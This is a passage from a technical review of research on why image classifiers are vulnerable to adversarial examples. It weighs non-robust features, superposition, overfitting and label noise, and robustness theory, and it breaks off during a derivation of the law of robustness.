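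The sampling method makes this explanation more plausible. Every sample begins as noise, and a collection of pure noise images has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, a slight change takes the noise past the 0.9 threshold, so the samples stay almost as varied as the original noise. Their measured dimension is then high because the network is easy to fool. If a network is hard to fool, the samples must change a great deal and may end up resembling one another. The measured dimension and the distance travelled both depend on how much the noise has to change, so their correlation is weak evidence for the theory. The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 is much harder to reach with them than with standard networks, which often exceed 95%.

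Considerable robustness is also possible without low dimension. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, even though its participation ratios ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to over 3,000 for frogs and its samples were unrecognisable. A better test of cause and effect would be to train networks specifically to shrink these sets, without showing them adversarial examples, and measure whether their robust accuracy rises.

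## Predictive patterns that people do not see

Tiny changes can add up to a wrong label only if a network relies on differences that are small in each pixel. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that networks rely on such differences because some of them predict the label, on new images as well as on the training images. In their account, learning these patterns helps a network trained only for accuracy on unaltered images, and an attack changes the patterns so that they indicate a wrong label.

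### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over all images. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary images:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

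Here E is the average over images and their labels. A feature is robustly useful if a positive correlation remains after an attacker has changed every image in the most harmful way within the budget:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ = 0, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

For example, suppose two independent measurements follow bell curves within each class. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. After rescaling, their correlations with the label are 0.71 and 0.89, so the second is the better predictor. An attacker who can change either measurement by 0.2 can reduce the first correlation to 0.57 and the second to −0.89. The best classifier for ordinary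 images relies mainly on the second measurement. It is right 98.7% of the time on those images, but only 9% of the time under changes of total length 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time on ordinary images and 78.8% of the time under the same changes.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker is limited by the length of the change, but the classifier's output depends on the size of the change relative to the ordinary spread within a class. If one measurement has a standard deviation of 1 within a class and another has a standard deviation of 0.05, a change of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the first and four standard deviations in the second.

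Standard training has no reason to prefer robust features. If a classifier adds up features with weights w_f and a constant b, the simplest version of its training loss is:

loss = −E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]

This formula includes only one property of a feature, its correlation with the label on unaltered images. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises reliance on any feature that an attacker can reverse.

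### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

If this account is right, a network that never encounters useful non-robust features should become fairly robust through standard training. Nobody can delete these features from photographs directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep. The last layer but one of such a network produces a list of numbers, g(x), from which the final layer computes the class scores. For every CIFAR-10 training image x, they took another training image at random and altered it in 1,000 gradient steps until its list nearly matched that of x:

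minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

The rebuilt image x_r keeps the label of x. It contains the features that the robust network uses to recognise x, and everything else comes from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images, using standard training, and tested it on the ordinary test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

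| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, rebuilt with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

At a budget of 0.25, the gap between accuracy and robustness fell from about 91 points to 37. The control rules out the rebuilding process as the cause. Standard training therefore doesn't always make a network completely vulnerable, and the result depends heavily on the training images. However, the robust features came from an adversarially trained network, and the new network acquired only part of that network's robustness.

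### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard network. For each training image, they chose a target class t, used PGD to find a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as t, and stored the perturbed image with the label t. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled test images.

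They chose the target class, t, in two ways. In random relabelling, every class is equally likely to be t, so the label is almost uncorrelated with what the picture visibly shows. In fixed relabelling, t is always the next class in the list, so every cat in CIFAR-10 is labelled "deer". They also used a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

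| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 original categories into nine classes, but one in nine is not a fair baseline because 118 of those categories are dogs.

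Fixed relabelling is the harder test. A network that learnt from visible shapes would learn to call cats "deer", make the corresponding mistake for every other class, and score close to zero on ordinary images. One that learnt from the faint patterns in the perturbations would associate deer patterns with "deer" and recognise ordinary deer. The network's accuracy was 43.7%, so it often used the faint patterns even though the visible shapes also predicted its training labels perfectly.

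Replications on CIFAR-10 confirm that such training works, but their accuracy figures differ widely. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling, while *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports 46.8% and 21.9%.

The argument against overfitting as the explanation depends on this experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, compare it with a hypothetical case in which a classifier gives a large weight to a feature that doesn't predict the label on new images. An attacker could exploit that feature, but a second network trained on the resulting adversarial examples would learn to rely on it and fail on the ordinary test set. The second network in the real experiment succeeded, so the perturbations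 must contain information about the classes that holds for new images. The same features raise a network's clean accuracy on test images and lower its robust accuracy, which explains how it can have a small standard generalisation gap and a huge accuracy–robustness gap.

Engstrom and colleagues add that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples arise this way. This means a classifier without any overfitting could still be vulnerable.

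### Could something else have taught the network?

A perturbation towards "deer" might make a picture very slightly more deer-like in its robust features as well. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this could contribute. He took ten linear features whose robustness to ℓ2 changes of 0.25 can be checked by calculation, and trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only those features. With random relabelling, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features might leak more. (He compares it with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.)

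With fixed relabelling, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, below chance. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed fixed relabelling to deal with leakage. A cat picture labelled "deer" still has robust features that strongly indicate "cat", and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy with fixed relabelling, so the 43.7% from that experiment is better evidence that these features are predictive than the 63.3% from random relabelling.

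*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network for two passes through CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiments are a case of distillation, in which one network passes on what it has learnt to another through the labels it assigns.

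Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but do not consider it an objection. Distillation can pass on useful features only if the first network's answers depend on them. For example, a half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green, and a second network trained on its answers can then learn the link between green and frogs, which is somewhat useful. Engstrom and colleagues also point to adversarial examples that match the first network's answers just as well, but from which a second network learns nothing useful.

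### Blind spots of a single network

Those examples come from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He wanted perturbations that fool one network f without containing any feature of the target class. He trained ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ on the same data from different random starting weights, and searched within the budget for an image x′ that minimises:

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

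The first term pushes f towards the target class t, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class y. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the ordinary test accuracy of a network trained on the examples with fixed relabelling.

| Attack | Fools the network under attack | Fools a newly trained network | Test accuracy after training on the examples |
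|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% is below chance because the new network learnt from the visible shapes. When Nakkiran scored it on the shifted labels, counting "deer" as correct for a cat, its accuracy was 75.9%. Even the network trained on the PGD examples scored higher on the shifted labels (40.4%) than on the true ones, so the visible shapes influenced it more than the perturbations did. With ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2.5, accuracy was higher on the true labels (33.2%) than on the shifted ones (27.3%).

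Nakkiran also built a problem in which every image is nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel. But after a network had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Nakkiran attributes the first network's vulnerability to overfitting and label noise, since no direction in the data is intrinsically fragile. Engstrom and colleagues accept both results as proof that adversarial examples can also come from faults in a network.

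Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition of a feature, because any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary images. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related construction, in which adding a useless fragile signal to a useful robust one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such features, but fixed relabelling rules them out as an explanation of the results, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the examples would associate the useful part with the wrong class.

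Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks produce each. They trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start, and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average class probabilities for an image. They divided this change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A resulting score near 1 means the perturbation changed the image for the copies as much as a change of class would. A score near 0 means the example exploits a blind spot of one particular network, which they call an adversarial bug.

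The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that lowers the loss under the worst small change to the network's parameters, without altering the images.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
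| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Blind spots account for most of the few successful attacks at 1/255, where the standard network still classifies 66.5% of images correctly. At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on this network also changes the copies' answers. Blind spots are still common at 8/255, where Nakkiran found one for 98.6% of images, but PGD tends to find feature-based perturbations when the budget allows them.

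The results for sharpness-aware minimisation suggest that blind spots and easily manipulated features are separate weaknesses. It reduced the share of blind spots, but the average change needed to manipulate the features stayed at about 3 steps out of 255, compared with 13 for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues also applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training to finished adversarial examples. About 95% of the PGD examples kept their target label, while 86% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method reverted to the original label. A limitation of the classification is that it treats transfer to the copies as evidence of a real feature, although networks with the same design and training data could also share a flaw.

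### Why attacks transfer between networks

The 2013 experiments showed that perturbations computed on one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to features the networks share. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, so different networks are likely to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that reverses a feature for one network also reverses it for the others. The same reasoning applies to networks trained on separate sets of images.

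To test this, they made examples with fixed relabelling on a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on them. The architectures that then scored highest on ordinary test images were also the ones that attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled most often. Five architectures are a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they neither fool other networks nor train them to classify ordinary images.

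Springer and colleagues think that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than separate statistical quirks of the dataset. They took networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 images, which should have learnt mainly non-robust features, and tested them on images rebuilt from the features of robust networks. Accuracy was 21% to 23% after random relabelling. After fixed relabelling, where leakage can't help, it was 11% to 14%, only slightly better than guessing. More direct support for their view comes from the finding that perturbations computed on robust networks transferred to other networks better than those computed on standard ones. This makes sense if an attack on a robust network has to alter a larger pattern whose small parts other networks also use.

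### Are these features useful to other learning methods?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help more than one kind of learning. They compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that don't:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same picture.
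- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues applied all four learning methods to CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from the features of either a robust or a standard supervised network. After training, they added a linear classifier and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised learning. They also found that attacks transfer well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture is the same.

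The low ratio has another possible cause. An image rebuilt from a standard network's features still looks mostly like the random picture it started from, which is unrelated to its label. A method that learns without labels will mainly represent that visible picture, so it would do badly here even if the faint patterns predicted the label very well. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that correlates with the label, and Li and colleagues don't dispute that non-robust features do. The poor transfer between learning methods also fits the original account, because networks that learn different features should have different weaknesses.

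Li and colleagues raise a stronger objection to the experiment with rebuilt images. They repeated it and found that the supervised network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network trained by contrastive learning on a similar set of rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 0.23% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They infer that robust features alone don't make a network robust, and that part of the vulnerability lies in the model.

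Crawford and colleagues considered whether blind spots could be that missing part. Their network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. But fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on their network scored below 0.1, so most exploited features that the network shared with its copies. It had apparently learnt non-robust features again. They suggest that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, much as Springer and colleagues propose, and that a network trained in the standard way on rebuilt images can pick out the non-robust parts. If so, the objection shows that a dataset is a poor way to pass on robust features, but it doesn't settle how robust a network would be if it used only robust features.

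### Features that share dimensions

A different explanation starts from how a network stores features. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The cost is interference. If feature i has direction vᵢ (of length one) and strength aᵢ, the layer's output is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and the network reads feature j as:

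vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum on the right is what the other features add to or subtract from the reading.

For example, suppose a network represents evidence for four classes as the directions north, east, south and west in a two-dimensional space. The evidence is 1.0 for north, 0.8 for east and 0.1 each for south and west. Opposite directions cancel, so the net evidence is 0.9 for north and 0.7 for east, and the network outputs "north". An attacker then changes each amount by 0.06, raising east and south and lowering north and west. North still has more evidence than east, 0.94 against 0.86, but the net evidence is now 0.94 − 0.16 = 0.78 for north and 0.86 − 0.04 = 0.82 for east, so the network outputs "east". The same attack would fail if each class had its own dimension.

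*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability rose together with the number of features per dimension in small artificial networks, but its authors hesitated to say how much this matters in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation interference should favour and compared it with what attacks actually find. For a linear network that compresses its input with a matrix W and reads class c along direction w_c, the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to:

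Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In artificial tasks with more classes than dimensions, PGD found almost exactly this direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

These artificial networks also suggest why attacks transfer between networks more often in some cases than in others. When the inputs for different classes were independent, each new network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when the inputs were correlated in a way that forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. This adds a mechanism to Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, since correlations in the data lead separately trained networks to similar weaknesses.

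Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classification step and attacked the networks with perturbations of 2/255. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another should shift the scores of all the other classes, and correlated these predictions with the shifts that the perturbation was pushing towards. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

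The network with the highest correlation has an accuracy of only 58.7% on unaltered images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional network. But networks without a narrow layer can show the same effect. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations show that interference shapes attacks on compressed networks, but not that a network without interference would be robust.

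Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements the account based on non-robust features. The two accounts are compatible, since a pattern that predicts the label can also be easy to manipulate because of how a network stores it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility mainly to the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

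*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, the paper reports only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. The decisive test would be to reduce superposition in such a classifier without adversarial training and measure whether its robust accuracy rises.

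## Whether overfitting to the training images causes the vulnerability

Non-robust features could make a network vulnerable even without overfitting, but real networks may overfit as well. According to the overfitting hypothesis, standard training produces a function that is correct on the training images but erratic between them. Many different functions fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, and a network with millions of parameters can represent them. The standard loss depends only on the training images, so it doesn't penalise a function whose label changes a short distance from each one. An attack would then only need to find the nearest point where the label changes.

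Overfitting here can mean either a large standard generalisation gap or an exact fit to noisy labels, where the network reproduces even the training labels that are wrong. Researchers call the second kind benign overfitting if the model still predicts new cases almost as well as possible.

Evidence about overfitting in one sense doesn't settle whether a model overfits in the other. For example, in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) report a standard ResNet-50 that matches 99.98% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, some of which are wrong, and classifies 95.25% of test images correctly. Its generalisation gap on unaltered images is below five percentage points, but the wrong labels it has fitted may still make it easier to attack.

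### Vulnerable classifiers with almost no generalisation gap

The 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples contained evidence against the first version of the hypothesis. Szegedy and colleagues trained several classifiers on MNIST digits and measured the average distortion (root mean square change per pixel) that reduced each one's accuracy on its training images to 0%. Weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting.

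| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |

Neither kind of overfitting can explain the first linear classifier's weakness. Its standard generalisation gap is 0.7 points, and fooling it takes about the same distortion as fooling the two networks, which fit their training images perfectly. Its score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so it can't be erratic between training images. It also has too few parameters (7,850 for 60,000 training images) to fit every label, and it gets 6.7% of them wrong.

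Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the classifier, from 0.062 to 0.14, but raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. If overfitting had caused the vulnerability, reducing it should have improved accuracy on new images too. Even the most heavily penalised classifier, which did slightly better on test images than on training images, fell to 0% accuracy at a distortion of 0.14. With random noise more than twice as large (0.3), its error rate was 22.7%, slightly above its usual 21.2%.

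Goodfellow and colleagues found that other remedies for overfitting did little against attacks on deep networks. One is dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any particular combination of them. A network trained with dropout misclassified 0.94% of ordinary MNIST test images, but this kind of network misclassified 89.4% of images altered with one gradient-sign step at ε = 0.25. They also tested a model that learns to represent the images as well as their labels, on the theory that this would constrain it more. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary images and 97.5% under the same attack.

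These experiments used small models and handwritten digits. They show that a classifier can be extremely vulnerable with almost no standard generalisation gap, but they do not rule out that overfitting makes a large network more vulnerable.

### How much depends on the particular training images

If adversarial examples came only from the peculiarities of one training set, they should not fool a network trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered test images to fool each network and tested the other two on them. Each cell in the table gives the error rates for the two directions of transfer. On unaltered test images, all three networks had error rates of about 2%.

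| What the two networks share | Smallest perturbations that fool the first (about 0.06) | Same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images only | 6.3% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Layer sizes only | 5.9% and 8.2% | 27% and 43% |
| Neither | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |

Random noise of the same sizes produced error rates of only 2.2% to 2.8%. The enlarged perturbations therefore caused many more errors than noise in networks trained on entirely different images, which overfitting alone can't explain. The smallest perturbations transferred weakly, but they move an image barely past the first network's decision boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly.

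The same figures suggest that the training images do matter. Enlarged perturbations almost always fooled a network trained on the same half of the images, despite its different layer sizes, but fooled one trained on the other half only 22% to 50% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting", so overfitting may still contribute. The experiment used only three small networks, so it can't show how much of the vulnerability depends on the training sample.

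Goodfellow and colleagues point out that different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. There would be no reason to expect this if each model behaved erratically in its own way between training images. They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, to see whether individual quirks would cancel out. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool all twelve networks together, and 87.9% when the attack targeted only one of them. This rules out quirks of a single random start as the main cause, but not quirks of the training set, because all twelve networks learnt from the same digits. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are better evidence against quirks of the training set.

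### What fitting a wrong label does nearby

The case that overfitting causes the vulnerability is stronger when some training labels are wrong. Suppose one cat photograph in the training set is labelled "dog" and a network fits that label. Any test photograph of a cat close enough to that image is then vulnerable, because an attacker can alter it to match the mislabelled image, which the network classifies as "dog". The network may still classify nearly every ordinary cat photograph correctly.

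Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that a set of k small balls of radius ρ contains at least a share c₁ of all images, that each ball contains images of only one class, and that a random image falls into any given ball with a probability of at least c₂/k. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training images m satisfies

m ≥ (k / (ηc₂)) · ln(k/δ)

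then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels is vulnerable on at least a share c₁ of images, at a budget of 2ρ.

A given training image has a probability of at least ηc₂/k of landing in a given ball and having a wrong label. The probability that none of the m images does so is at most exp(−mηc₂/k), which the condition on m keeps below δ/k. Summing over all k balls gives a probability of at most δ that any ball lacks a mislabelled training image. When every ball contains one, every test image in a ball is within 2ρ of a point that the classifier gets wrong, because two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart.

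For example, suppose 100 balls contain 90% of all images in equal shares, and 1% of labels are wrong. Then about 102,000 training images are enough to make at least 90% of images vulnerable, with 99% confidence. This result holds for any classifier that fits its training data perfectly.

However, the theorem requires images to be close to one another. Two photographs of different cats usually differ at many pixels by far more than 8/255, the usual limit on alterations, so few CIFAR-10 test images can have a mislabelled training image within that limit. Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than fitting label noise alone would make them.

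Their experiments show the mechanism when the images are packed closely enough. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was slight, the network couldn't distinguish the mislabelled images from the rest, so it failed to fit their labels and remained robust. When the pixel noise was stronger, it fitted every label, and for a range of noise rates its error on new images stayed close to zero while its error under attack jumped.

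Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the network's internal representations of its inputs. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the theorem suggests. After 20 training iterations, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones. It had far fewer adversarial examples at that point than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted both. Nakkiran's network for nearly black and nearly white images became fragile in the same way. On the full MNIST dataset, randomising more of the labels increased error under attack much faster than ordinary test error.

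Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong, and found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets also. Standard training fitted these wrong labels, but adversarial training did not. In a test on MNIST with 15% of the labels randomised, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But randomising 15% of 60,000 labels among ten classes should make about 8,100 of them wrong, so this network apparently fitted most of the wrong labels too.

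Sanyal and colleagues state that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens their theorem but also reports that human labelling mistakes reduce robustness less than uniformly random mistakes at the same rate. Experiments with randomised labels may therefore exaggerate the effect of labelling errors in real datasets.

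Sanyal and colleagues propose a second cause, which is almost the opposite of overfitting. They argue that standard training tends to produce decision boundaries that are too simple to stay a safe distance from every image. To test this, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, which requires more boundaries, and then grouped its predictions into the dataset's broader classes. At every attack strength tested, it made fewer errors than a network trained directly on the broader classes.

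### How overfitting can be harmless until someone attacks

The argument from nearby mislabelled images works only if the images are densely packed. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) describes a mechanism that works when inputs are far apart. The paper studies linear regression, which predicts a number from an input x as the weighted sum x · w. The training labels follow a true linear rule plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The fitted model is the shortest weight vector w that reproduces all n training labels exactly.

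An attacker who can move the input by a distance α in the ℓ2 norm can shift the prediction by α‖w‖. Hao and Zhang show that the average squared error under attack lies between

ordinary error + α²‖w‖²

and twice that amount, with the ordinary error measured against the true rule. The damage therefore depends on how long fitting the noise makes w.

Suppose the inputs vary a great deal in a few directions and very slightly in a huge number of others. Call an input's components in these other directions its tail, and let T be the tail's typical squared length. In so many dimensions, the tails of different inputs are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore absorb the noise ξᵢ in the label of input i by adding (ξᵢ/T) × (tail of input i) to w. This changes the prediction for input i by ξᵢ, as required, and hardly affects any other input. The squared length of the addition is ξᵢ²/T, and for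 all n training inputs together it is about:

added squared length of w ≈ nσ²/T

If the tail has N directions with equal variance, the added squared error on a new, unaltered input is about σ²n/N, which is small when N is much larger than n.

Suppose there are n = 1,000 training inputs, noise with σ = 1, and N = 100,000 tail directions with a variance of 0.0001 each, so that T = 10. Fitting the noise adds a typical error of √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1 on new inputs. It also adds a vector of length √(1,000/10) = 10 to w, so an attack with α = 0.5 can shift the prediction by about 5, which is 50 times the error added on ordinary inputs. The attack has a larger effect because it can follow the pattern of fitted noise directly, while ordinary inputs almost never line up with it.

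Hao and Zhang prove that, under suitable conditions, the ordinary error goes to zero as n grows while the error under attack grows without limit, even though the true rule is robust. In this setting, the harm comes from fitting noise, not from fitting the training data exactly. Without noise, the shortest exact fit is a projection of the true weight vector, so it can't be longer than the true one and the model stays robust.

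Penalising the length of w doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hao and Zhang show that, under further conditions on the data, any strength of this penalty either lets the error under attack grow without limit or makes the ordinary error many times larger than it would be without a penalty. The penalised model's ordinary error may still become small, but more slowly.

Other theoretical results complicate this picture in both directions:

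- Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still be nearly optimal under moderate attacks. Hao and Zhang consider this compatible with their own result because it applies to low noise.
- A 2021 paper by Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues shows that exact fitting can reduce robustness in high dimensions even without noise. Hao and Zhang describe the effect in that work as mild.

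Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) extend the analysis from linear models to very wide neural networks in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation in which each weight changes so little during training that the network behaves like a fixed method of comparing new inputs with training inputs. Hao and Zhang also prove a theorem for such networks, but Hou and colleagues object that its assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

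Hou and colleagues prove that a network in this approximation has close to the lowest possible error under attack if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits n noisy labels exactly, its average squared error under attack is at least

D · log(nrᵈ)

Here r is the attacker's ℓ2 budget, d is the number of input dimensions, and D is a positive constant. The result holds only if nrᵈ grows without limit as n does.

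Intuitively, the logarithm appears because the attacker can move to the training input with the most extreme noise within reach. The number of training inputs within reach is roughly proportional to nrᵈ, and the network reproduces the noise at each of them. The largest of k random values from a bell curve grows roughly as √(log k), so its square grows as log k.

Hou and colleagues also trained a real network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points along a line. Its error under attack fell and then rose, and the final function had sharp spikes exactly at the noisy points. In the kernel approximation, the error on a medical dataset with ten input variables also fell and then rose, but it levelled off at a high value instead of growing without limit.

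This is the erratic function that the overfitting hypothesis describes, but the theorem's assumptions don't fit photographs. The theorem assumes that images fill the whole space. If they did, then with n = 50,000 images, d = 3,072 dimensions and a budget of r = 0.5, nrᵈ would be about 10⁻⁹²⁰, and an attacker would almost never have a noisy training point within reach. Real images fill far fewer dimensions and lie closer together. The theorem also concerns predicting numbers rather than classes, and the approximation doesn't allow the network to learn new features.

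### The law of robustness

Networks with many more parameters might be able to fit noisy labels without spikes. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculated how many parameters this would take. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number such that moving an input by any distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. For n noisy training points in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, fitting the labels more closely than the noise level requires, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

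L ≥ √(nd/p)

The law assumes that inputs have a length of about 1 and that their distribution has the concentration property behind the geometric theorems of 2018. A simplified version of the derivation has four steps:

1. In d dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically differs from its own average by only about L/√d.
2. To fit the labels more closely than the noise level, the function's values must match part of the random noise in the n labels. For a function chosen in advance, the chance of a substantial match is roughly exp(−nd/L²).
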